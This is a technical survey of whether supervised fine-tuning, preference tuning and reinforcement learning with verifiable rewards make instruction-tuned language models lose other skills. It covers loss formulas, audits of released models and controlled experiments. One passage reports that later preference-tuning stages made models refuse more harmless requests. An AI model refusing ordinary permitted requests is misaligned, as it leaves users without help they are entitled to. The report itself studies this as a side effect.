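# Does Reinforcement Learning or Preference Tuning Make Instruction-Tuned Language Models Forget Other Skills?

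## The question, the training methods and the measures

When developers train a finished chat model further on a target task, such as mathematics, legal questions or the use of software tools, it usually improves at that task. It may also get worse at out-of-domain tasks, which the new training data do not cover. This fall in performance is called forgetting. Three training methods are in common use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

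Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the problem in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They asked two models to find the remainder when a degree-ten polynomial is divided by x² − 1, and to write the whole response in lowercase. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general chat model, kept to lowercase but made an arithmetic error and answered −8x + 3. OpenThinker2-32B, which is the same model after SFT on worked mathematical solutions, found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but used capital letters at the start of sentences and in R(x), its name for the remainder.

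The pattern held on average over eight such pairs of models. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 11.3% to 56.0%. The score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check (length, keywords, layout), fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third benchmark, MathIF, which tests both abilities at once by attaching one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems. On MathIF, the share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while the share of responses that met every constraint fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

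### Instruction-tuned models and base models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers a request instead of continuing the text. A chat template, a fixed set of markers, separates the user's words from the model's. π0 stands for the instruction-tuned starting model and π for the model after further training.

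Much of the research on forgetting starts from base models rather than instruction-tuned ones. For example, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning by applying each to the same base model with identical data. This isolates the effect of the training method well, but there are reasons to doubt that such results carry over to instruction-tuned models.

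A base model has less instruction-following to lose. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B that Fu and colleagues trained met all the MathIF constraints on 15.95% of problems before training and 7.86% after SFT. Its score halved, but the eight-point fall looks small beside the 29-point fall in Tang's pairs. A base model's score also depends heavily on whether the model can follow the test's format. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, had to put worked examples in the prompt solely to show base models the answer format. Training that teaches a model to answer questions at all can raise many scores together and so hide a loss. They found that reasoning training greatly improved mathematics and logic in base models, with generally low forgetting, whereas its effects on instruction-tuned models were small with little data and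 mixed with more data.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that its findings on base models "do not immediately transfer" to the models people use, and runs separate experiments on an instruction-tuned one. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) study only instruction-tuned models, for the practical reason that organisations adapting someone else's model commonly start from the aligned version.

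### What each method optimises

SFT minimises the following loss, here in the form that Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, use:

L(SFT) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the given answer, yₜ is its t-th token, and π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model assigns to that token based on the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Training therefore pushes hardest where the given answer differs most from what the model would have written, and unfamiliar wording counts as much as unfamiliar facts.

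DPO needs two answers to each prompt, a preferred one, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss:

L(DPO) = − log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x) ] )

Each fraction is the probability of an answer under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, normally the starting model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the problem of maximizing reward minus β times the model's divergence from the reference.

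At the first step π equals π0, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. If the preferred answer instead drops to half its old probability and the rejected one to an eighth, the bracket is again 1.39 and the loss is the same. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as both answers become less likely and probability moves to answers that nobody rated.

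For RLVR most studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the current model samples a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a second, trained model. In RLVR a checking program supplies them, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes GRPO out in this binary form. The algorithm then turns rewards into advantages, which express how good an answer was compared with the others to the same prompt:

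Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, a model sampled four times on the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" might answer 408, 398, 408 and 418. The first and third answers are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Each token gets the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The update therefore raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones, with equal weight.

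If only one of the four answers were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer would get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. Under GRPO, the model learns from problems that it solves some of the time. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from the prompt unless the objective has another term.

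The whole objective, which training maximises, is:

J(GRPO) = average over answers and tokens of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ) − β KL(π ‖ π0)

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the copy that sampled the answer. At the first update after sampling, ρ is 1, and the step is the direction that makes the token more likely, multiplied by a score for how good the outcome was. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* gives this form for the whole family of algorithms. If several updates reuse the same batch, clipping with the small constant ε removes any benefit from raising ρ above 1+ε for a good answer or lowering it below 1−ε for a bad one.

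The last term is an optional penalty on the KL divergence, defined below, between the trained model and the reference. *DeepSeekMath* set its weight β to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. Other papers omit the term, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which does so for simplicity and to save memory. With β at zero, the objective has no term that involves the starting model. Even with the penalty, the reference may change during training. The iterative version in *DeepSeekMath* replaces it with the current model at the start of each round. Two experiments that both report "GRPO" can therefore differ in whether they penalize drift from the starting model, which seems to be the difference most relevant to forgetting.

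### On-policy and off-policy data

Training answers are on-policy when the model, as it now is, has just sampled them. They are off-policy when they come from anywhere else, whether a person, a stronger model or an earlier state of the same model. (In reinforcement learning the model being trained is the "policy".)

SFT normally uses off-policy data. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), for example, a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the answers for the standard SFT runs. RLVR uses fresh samples. DPO usually learns from stored pairs of answers. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes the answers once, people label them, and the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. Developers who reuse a public preference dataset may be training on answers from other models.

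The division between on-policy and off-policy data is a matter of degree, and the loss does not strictly determine it. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written itself. Such data are on-policy at the first step and become more off-policy with every update. In another variant, the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), which keeps the data roughly on-policy. GRPO's data can also become slightly off-policy if it makes several updates per batch, though *DeepSeekMath* made only one. Developers could also apply the DPO loss to freshly sampled pairs. A comparison between ordinary SFT and ordinary RLVR changes both the loss and the source of the answers, so on its own it cannot show which of them matters.

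### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The KL divergence between the starting model π0 and the trained model π is zero when the two assign the same probabilities to all responses, and it is not symmetric. Suppose that, for some prompt, the starting model gives a full explanation half the time and a bare answer half the time, and the trained model gives the bare answer 90% of the time. Then KL(π0 ‖ π) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) = 0.51, while KL(π ‖ π0) = 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) = 0.37.

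The gap widens as explanations become rarer. When 99% of the trained model's answers are bare, KL(π0 ‖ π) is 1.61 and KL(π ‖ π0) is 0.64. As that share approaches 100%, KL(π0 ‖ π) grows without bound, while KL(π ‖ π0) never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. KL(π0 ‖ π) therefore increases sharply when the trained model stops doing something the starting model used to do. The penalty in GRPO uses the other direction, KL(π ‖ π0), as does the optimization problem from which DPO is derived. Researchers have proposed KL(π0 ‖ π), measured on prompts from the target task, as a predictor of forgetting.

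### Gain and drop

Chen and colleagues define two measures that serve for most comparisons. The gain is π's accuracy on the target task minus π0's. The drop is π0's accuracy minus π's on each out-of-domain task, averaged over those tasks. A negative drop means that the model improved on average at tasks it was not trained on.

For Tang's eight pairs, scores on AIME rose by 44.7 points. Instruction-following scores fell by 18.6 points on IFEval and 28.8 on MathIF. Scores also fell by 40.4 points on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, where Tang and colleagues checked only whether the word for "answer" appeared in the right language. The average drop over these three benchmarks is 29.3 points. Like every drop in this literature, it depends on which benchmarks are chosen.

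As Joshi and colleagues observe, a learning rate of zero produces no forgetting and no learning, so a small drop in old skills counts in a method's favor only if the gain on the new task is respectable. In an average, gains on some tasks can also cancel losses on others. After Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its scores rose by 0.4% on general knowledge and 0.7% on instruction following but fell by 16.4% on a measure of multilingual robustness. Some researchers therefore report the tasks with the largest drops separately.

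There are other ways to keep gains from cancelling out losses. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, count any improvement as zero before averaging, but this means that random noise can only raise their measure of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues count the individual questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after. Guessing inflates this count, since a model that guesses at random on two-option questions both before and after training will appear to have forgotten about a quarter of them. They therefore subtract an estimate of how many answers changed from right to wrong by chance.

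### What a lower score can mean

OpenThinker2 can presumably still recognize a lowercase letter, so a lower score need not mean lost knowledge. A model may have lost knowledge or skill, so that no reasonable prompt brings out the right answer. Its default behavior may instead have changed, so that it writes one sentence where it used to write a page, refuses more often, or ignores a requested layout, though it could still do what it did before. Or the measurement may be at fault, because the grading program cannot find the final answer in the text or the model reaches the output limit before giving one.

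In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the measured loss of skill differed greatly between two kinds of benchmark. They used SFT to teach three instruction-tuned models new facts from two fields, with 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs for each field. Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, without having it write anything.

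The median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20 after the training. The answers in the training data averaged about 30 tokens, while the starting models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote 155 words before the training. Afterwards it wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

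Failures to extract answers also lowered scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the share of responses in which the grading program could find no answer rose from 6% to 45%, while accuracy fell by 36 points. Much of the apparent collapse in reasoning is therefore a failure to present answers in the expected form, though probably not all of it. Some of the unreadable responses would have been wrong anyway, and a model that has stopped writing out its steps may really fail at problems that need them. The steady MMLU score also doesn't prove that all knowledge survived, since picking out the right option is easier than recalling it unaided.

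Token limits can cut off responses from models that have learned to write long chains of reasoning. Tang and colleagues allowed for this with a generous limit of 32,768 tokens for prompt and response together. On MathIF, under 4% of the trained models' responses were runaway or overlong, far too few to explain a fall of 29 points in constraint-following. Harmon and colleagues had trouble extracting answers from models specialised for programming, which might answer a question about an American president and then carry on into code. They caution that their measure of forgetting may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the models still have.

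Thede and colleagues divide their benchmark in a similar way. Its three groups of tests measure what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions about format, tools and long conversations. The researchers count harmful drift in any of the three as forgetting, which is reasonable from a user's point of view. This report also counts any fall relative to the starting model as forgetting, whatever its cause, though the cause matters a great deal when trying to explain or repair the damage.

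### What the evidence has to answer

For each of the three methods, does applying it to an instruction-tuned model cause drops in other skills? How large are those drops compared with the other methods' when the gains are similar? Do they come from the source of the training answers, the form of the loss, the presence or absence of a KL penalty, or how far the developer's settings let the model move? Chen and colleagues found that SFT causes more forgetting than RLVR, and they attribute the difference to RLVR's use of on-policy data. Joshi and colleagues reply that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from the learning rates and batch sizes that experimenters chose for it.

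## What audits of released models show

Researchers audit a released model by running the same tests on it and on the model its developer started from. They don't have to train anything, so an audit can cover dozens of models, including some that are far too expensive for a university to reproduce. Audits are therefore the best evidence of how much forgetting users encounter, but they are much weaker evidence of whether SFT, DPO or RLVR caused it.

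### Losses question by question

Harmon and colleagues ran the broadest audit, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sub-benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Their forgetting score is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, corrected for lucky guesses. They also report questions that went from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer.

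For a test with k answer options, they estimate the share that went from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′)

where a is the accuracy before training and a′ the accuracy after it. The first factor estimates how many questions the starting model got right by guessing, and the second is the trained model's error rate. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of questions going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Lucky guesses made up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the starting model's answers, so chance explains 2% and the forgetting score is 13%. A comparison of averages would show only the 10-point fall.

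The correction is probably too small. If the starting model guessed the answer to a question and the trained model still doesn't know it, the new guess will be wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. The remaining noise seems minor, though. Harmon and colleagues also made a second count, limited to flips that recurred in two runs with different random seeds, and the two measures agreed closely.

The table gives their totals for a selection of models, as percentages of questions.

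| Training stage | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 |
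| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1-32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| The same, much data | OpenThinker-7B | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| The same, much data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, much data | OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| The same, much data | OpenCodeReasoner-7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
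| The same, much data | Intellect-2 (32B) | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Most of these models gained more correct answers than they lost, and larger models generally lost fewer. The models that lost the most had been trained narrowly on code or mathematics, and part of their loss came from how they answered. The code models did not reply with a letter when the options were numbers, or they put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often ignored the prompt and sometimes switched to other languages. Harmon and colleagues also list OpenMath2-8B, with an even higher figure of 28.8%, among the instruction-tuned models. It does not belong there, because its "before" scores match those of the base version of Llama 3.1, which they apparently used for the comparison.

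Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 lose 25.3% of questions in their "culture" category. This result also needs caution because the category contains just two tasks, one about sports and one about films.

Harmon and colleagues contrast these modest losses with research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and often loses much of what it knew. One study they cite found that MMLU performance fell by about 10%. The contrast is more striking because their own measure counts every question a model newly gets wrong, without subtracting those it newly gets right. But continual learning researchers usually leave out the old material on purpose to see what happens, whereas commercial and open-source developers try to avoid damage and can discard a bad checkpoint. If these precautions work, released models should show little forgetting even if the training methods themselves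 are quite destructive.

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning, and they attribute differences between models to the breadth of the training data. This is weak evidence that the method makes no difference, because they audited few models trained with reinforcement learning, and forgetting in those models ranged from 1.3% for Intellect-2 to 21.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. With so few models and so much variation, the audit could easily miss a real difference between the methods. Intellect-2 is also a poor example of learning without forgetting, since its score on open-ended mathematics problems rose by only about two points.

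The size of the change to a model's weights also did not track forgetting in this audit. Training moved OpenThinker-7B's weights by 1.8% of their overall magnitude and OpenThinker3-7B's by about 20%, yet OpenThinker-7B forgot more. The size of the change did matter when Harmon and colleagues tried to repair the models by averaging their weights with those of the starting model. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly, but the averaged OpenThinker3-7B often repeated words without reaching an answer.

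### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached the opposite conclusion about the training method. They audited more than 20 open reasoning models on three groups of four benchmarks each: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning. The last group covers answering questions about a passage, following instructions (IFEval), detecting made-up statements, and applying common sense about time.

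For each group they average the relative change on its benchmarks:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

Their transferability index is then

TI = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of −50 means that the model's relative loss on the other group was half as large as its relative gain in mathematics.

On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT-trained models in the detailed results have a negative index, from −3.1 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to −166.3 for s1.1-7B. Five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning have a positive index, between 11.4 and 104.5, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, has an index of −6.8.

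This result is not decisive, because the two groups started from different kinds of model. All six reinforcement-learning models began as base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned ones. This difference favours reinforcement learning, since base models have less instruction-following to lose. It also means the audit contains no example of the case at issue here, reinforcement learning applied to an instruction-tuned model. Its fairest comparison is between two versions of General-Reasoner, both trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. The original, trained with reinforcement learning, has an index of 38.9. Huan and colleagues made the other by SFT on a stronger model's answers to questions from the same dataset, and it has an index of −56.6.

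The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. s1.1-7B has the worst index in this audit, yet it gained slightly more questions than it lost in Harmon's. Harmon's tests include nothing like IFEval, and the prompts spell out how to write the answer. A model that has kept its knowledge but follows instructions less reliably can therefore do well in Harmon's audit and badly in this one.

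Huan and colleagues also trained their own models from Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions with long written-out reasoning ("thinking") and another on solutions without it. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | IFEval alone |
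|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 69.2 |
| SFT, thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| SFT, no thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 70.0 |

(The group averages here follow from the individual scores. Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for GRPO on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

GRPO matched or beat SFT in mathematics without the collapse elsewhere, and the gap of nearly 28 points on IFEval is hard to dismiss. Other parts of the result are less reliable. The thinking SFT model fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on the test for made-up statements. Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the model had evidently stopped giving answers the grading program could read. Much of the improvement in "other reasoning" has a similar explanation. The base model scored 10.7% on a multiple-choice planning test,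 and all three trained models scored between 65% and 70%. Without that test, thinking SFT improved the group average by about one point, and GRPO by about ten.

The raw scores are a safer guide than the index, which magnifies such quirks. SFT without thinking lost less on the non-reasoning tasks than SFT with thinking, but its index is far worse (−250.2 against −41.2) because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small. GRPO's positive index of 29.3 comes almost entirely from the benchmark of questions about a passage, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

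GRPO ran without a KL penalty in this experiment, so a penalty cannot explain why it preserved other skills. But SFT learned from another model's answers while GRPO learned from its own, and SFT's learning rate was fifty times higher (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁶). Although learning rates for different losses aren't directly comparable, the experiment used only one setting for each method, so it cannot rule out the objection of Joshi and colleagues that badly chosen settings cause much of SFT's forgetting.

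To look for the cause, Huan and colleagues measured how far each trained model had moved from its base model. They took each trained model's response to a request for a resignation email and checked how the base model would have ranked every token. The rank had changed for 14 tokens with GRPO and 158 with SFT. Many of the 158 were "Wait", a habit from long mathematical solutions that doesn't help in an email. The KL divergence between trained and base model on IFEval was 0.019 for GRPO and 0.283 for SFT without thinking.

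On non-reasoning tasks, their measure of internal change was almost the same for the two models, although one lost more than half its average score and the other improved. The measure tracks how far the average activations (the numbers inside the network) shift along their two main directions of variation. The shift was 38.2 for thinking SFT and 36.9 for GRPO.

### Perception in vision-language models

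Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found losses in models that RLVR is supposed to have improved. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, with open reasoning models derived from it. On LISA, which tests locating the object a sentence describes, the starting model scored 65.1, VLAA-Thinker-7B 63.1, Vision-R1-7B 47.3 and OpenVLThinker-7B 42.7. On OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, the starting model scored 39.5, VLAA-Thinker 40.2, OpenVLThinker 28.3 and Vision-R1 24.6.

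Some of these falls may be artefacts. Vision-R1 scored exactly zero on a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, which no model that gives readable answers would do. OpenVLThinker scored below its starting model even on three tests of visual mathematics, the kind of task it was built for, so the test conditions may not have suited it. The audited models include some trained on written chains of thought as well as some trained by reinforcement, so the losses cannot all be attributed to RLVR. Phan and colleagues name faithfulness among the lost abilities, but they report no separate test of it, only benchmarks of perception, knowledge, reasoning and robustness.

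Their own training run is better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 70,000 reasoning problems, with no KL penalty and no general data. RLVR did cause forgetting here, but mainly of the skill tested by LISA, where the score fell from 65.1 to 57.6. The OCRBench v2 score fell by less than a point, and scores on the other seven benchmarks all rose. On one of those seven, which uses everyday questions from blind people, the score rose from 50.8 to 62.5.

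Phan and colleagues propose a remedy called RECAP, which mixes general tasks into the training and keeps adjusting their weights. For each objective k, it compares the average loss over the last ten steps with the average over the ten before, and measures how much the loss fluctuates:

cₖ = earlier average / recent average
iₖ = standard deviation / (earlier average + recent average)

The weight of objective k is proportional to exp((cₖ + iₖ)/T), with T set to 5. Objectives that are still improving or unstable get more weight than those that have settled, such as using the right answer format.

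RECAP raised the LISA score to 67.2 and slightly improved most of the reasoning scores. Mixing in the added data seems to matter more than how it is weighted. Equal weights brought LISA back to 65.2, and RECAP's own weights are nearly equal late in training. If one objective has settled (c = 1, i = 0) and another still fluctuates (c = 1, i = 0.3), their weights differ by only 6%. Adding a KL penalty to the equally weighted mixture left LISA at 65.1 and lowered the reasoning scores. The added data included RefCOCO, which also involves locating described objects, so LISA was no longer really an out-of-domain task.

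### Developers' results stage by stage

Some developers publish scores for successive checkpoints of one model. These comparisons hold the architecture and pretraining fixed, but each training stage uses its own data.

Many of the published scores rise. In *EngGPT2* (2026), MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 50.4 to 50.7 after SFT and to 57.3 after APO, a relative of DPO. Scores on the AIME 2026 competition rose from 47 to 53 to 70 over the same stages. The developers chose these three or so benchmarks as a snapshot, so the table would not reveal a loss in a narrow skill. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) independently tested the open model OLMo-2-7B on recalling information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

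More refusals are a recurring side effect of preference tuning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applied SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, and finally alignment with a written charter. Reinforcement learning raised IFEval by 5.6 points in the smaller model and 7.3 in the larger. During the later alignment stages, both models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar change in OLMo 3 Instruct 7B. After DPO, the model made more claims supported by evidence but also refused more often. RLVR then raised the proportion of supported claims.

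Later training stages can also undo specialised gains. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that thinking-mode scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell after reasoning training was followed by another round of SFT and then reinforcement learning on general tasks. To keep the extra SFT from damaging what the model had learned, the developers had it write its own answers for the thinking part of the data and kept the good ones. The general reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction-following, answer format and tool use.

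Other developers take different precautions. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) runs its main stage of RLVR on all task environments together, which it says helps prevent regressions on individual tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains on one domain at a time, starting with human preferences and instruction-following and then moving to mathematics, code and software engineering. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), describes conflicts between domains, such as between following instructions strictly and giving answers people like, and includes a later stage that can recover scores lost during the more specialised stages.

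By contrast, the developers of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code applied GRPO to code alone. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that the model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps when it had ten items to track. So when an RLVR-trained model shows no losses, the mixture of training tasks may be the reason.

### Why audits cannot isolate the training method

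OpenThinker2-32B and Intellect-2 show why it is hard to attribute differences in forgetting to the training method. Both descend from Qwen2.5-32B, and in Harmon's audit the SFT-trained OpenThinker2 forgot 2.9% of questions, while the reinforcement-trained Intellect-2 forgot 1.3%. But OpenThinker2 started from a general chat model and learned from a stronger model's solutions, while Intellect-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already been through reasoning training, and learned from its own attempts. They also differ in training problems, amount of computation and, most importantly, how much they improved. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Auditing more models does not help if the same differences recur, as they do in Huan's sample, where reinforcement learning was nearly always applied to a base model and SFT to an instruction-tuned one.

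*Olmo 3* (2025) came closer to isolating one factor by comparing two ways of training an SFT model on the same preference data. Continued SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered scores on every evaluation task, whereas DPO on the pairs raised scores. The preferred answers were identical, so their source cannot by itself explain the drop. The loss function or the added contrast with rejected answers must have mattered. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the model that started from DPO still did at least as well on every task as the one that started from SFT.

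## Supervised fine-tuning against RLVR in controlled experiments

A controlled experiment avoids the main weakness of audits. Researchers train copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same prompts, some with SFT and some with RLVR, and then give all of them the same tests. Two such studies, from September and October 2025, found that RLVR causes far less forgetting than SFT. In November 2026 Joshi and colleagues reran part of that work with gentler SFT settings, which closed much of the gap, and in one case all of it.

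The dispute centers on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and the batch size, which is the number of training answers in each update. By changing these settings, a developer can go through the same data in a few large updates or many small ones. For example, two epochs over 12,000 answers take about 190 updates at a batch size of 128 and 1,500 at a batch size of 16.

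### The best trade-offs each method can reach

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use. In the tool-use task, the model reads a description of a software tool and writes the call that carries out a user's request. For RLVR, they used GRPO with 64 sampled answers per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0, and no KL penalty. SFT needs worked solutions, which the mathematics dataset lacked, so they sampled up to 16 per problem from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one that reached the right result. They did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o.

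The experiments measured forgetting on MMLU, IFEval and four other benchmarks: HumanEval (writing short programs), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions).

Each run produces a gain on the new task and a drop on the old ones, and both would have been different with another learning rate. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models and compared the two methods' Pareto frontiers. A run lies on the frontier if no other run of the same method did better on the new task without doing worse on the old ones. Suppose one run gains 20 points and drops 3, another gains 18 and drops 5, and a third gains 25 and drops 9. The first run has a larger gain and a smaller drop than the second, so the frontier consists of the first and the third.

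The SFT sweep covered five learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, four batch sizes from 16 to 128, two learning rate schedules, and one or two epochs, giving 80 possible combinations. The GRPO sweep covered five learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one or two updates per batch of samples, giving 10. The imbalance favours SFT, since testing more settings tends to improve a method's best results.

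GRPO still preserved old skills much better than SFT. As its accuracy on the new task rose, its scores on the old benchmarks hardly moved. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of old skills. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old skills until accuracy on the new task reached a moderate level, then lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. The contrast also appeared in OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model that the researchers trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

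A repeat of the chemistry experiment used 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, but only with SFT. The larger models started from higher scores but lost old skills in much the same way when trained to high accuracy.

A frontier addresses the complaint about badly chosen settings better than a single run, because it shows the least damage each method does at each level of gain. However, it does not show how often a method goes wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues discarded every run more than two accuracy points from the frontier before fitting the curves, so a GRPO setting that badly damaged the model would not have affected the curve.

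### Gains and drops in four models

Chen and colleagues tested more models with fewer settings. They started from the instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training a model on one of these tasks, they measured its drop on the other two, on the MATH set of competition problems, and on the safety tests WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

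GRPO sampled five answers per prompt and used a KL penalty of weight 0.05. Standard SFT trained on answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while a variant called Self-SFT trained on the starting model's own correct answers. The table gives the results for standard SFT and GRPO on the two larger models, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
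|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Training the Llama model on Countdown with SFT raised its accuracy on the puzzles by 25.5 points, but its average accuracy on the five other tasks fell by 36.4 points. With GRPO, its accuracy on the puzzles rose by 60.4 points and its average on the other tasks rose by half a point.

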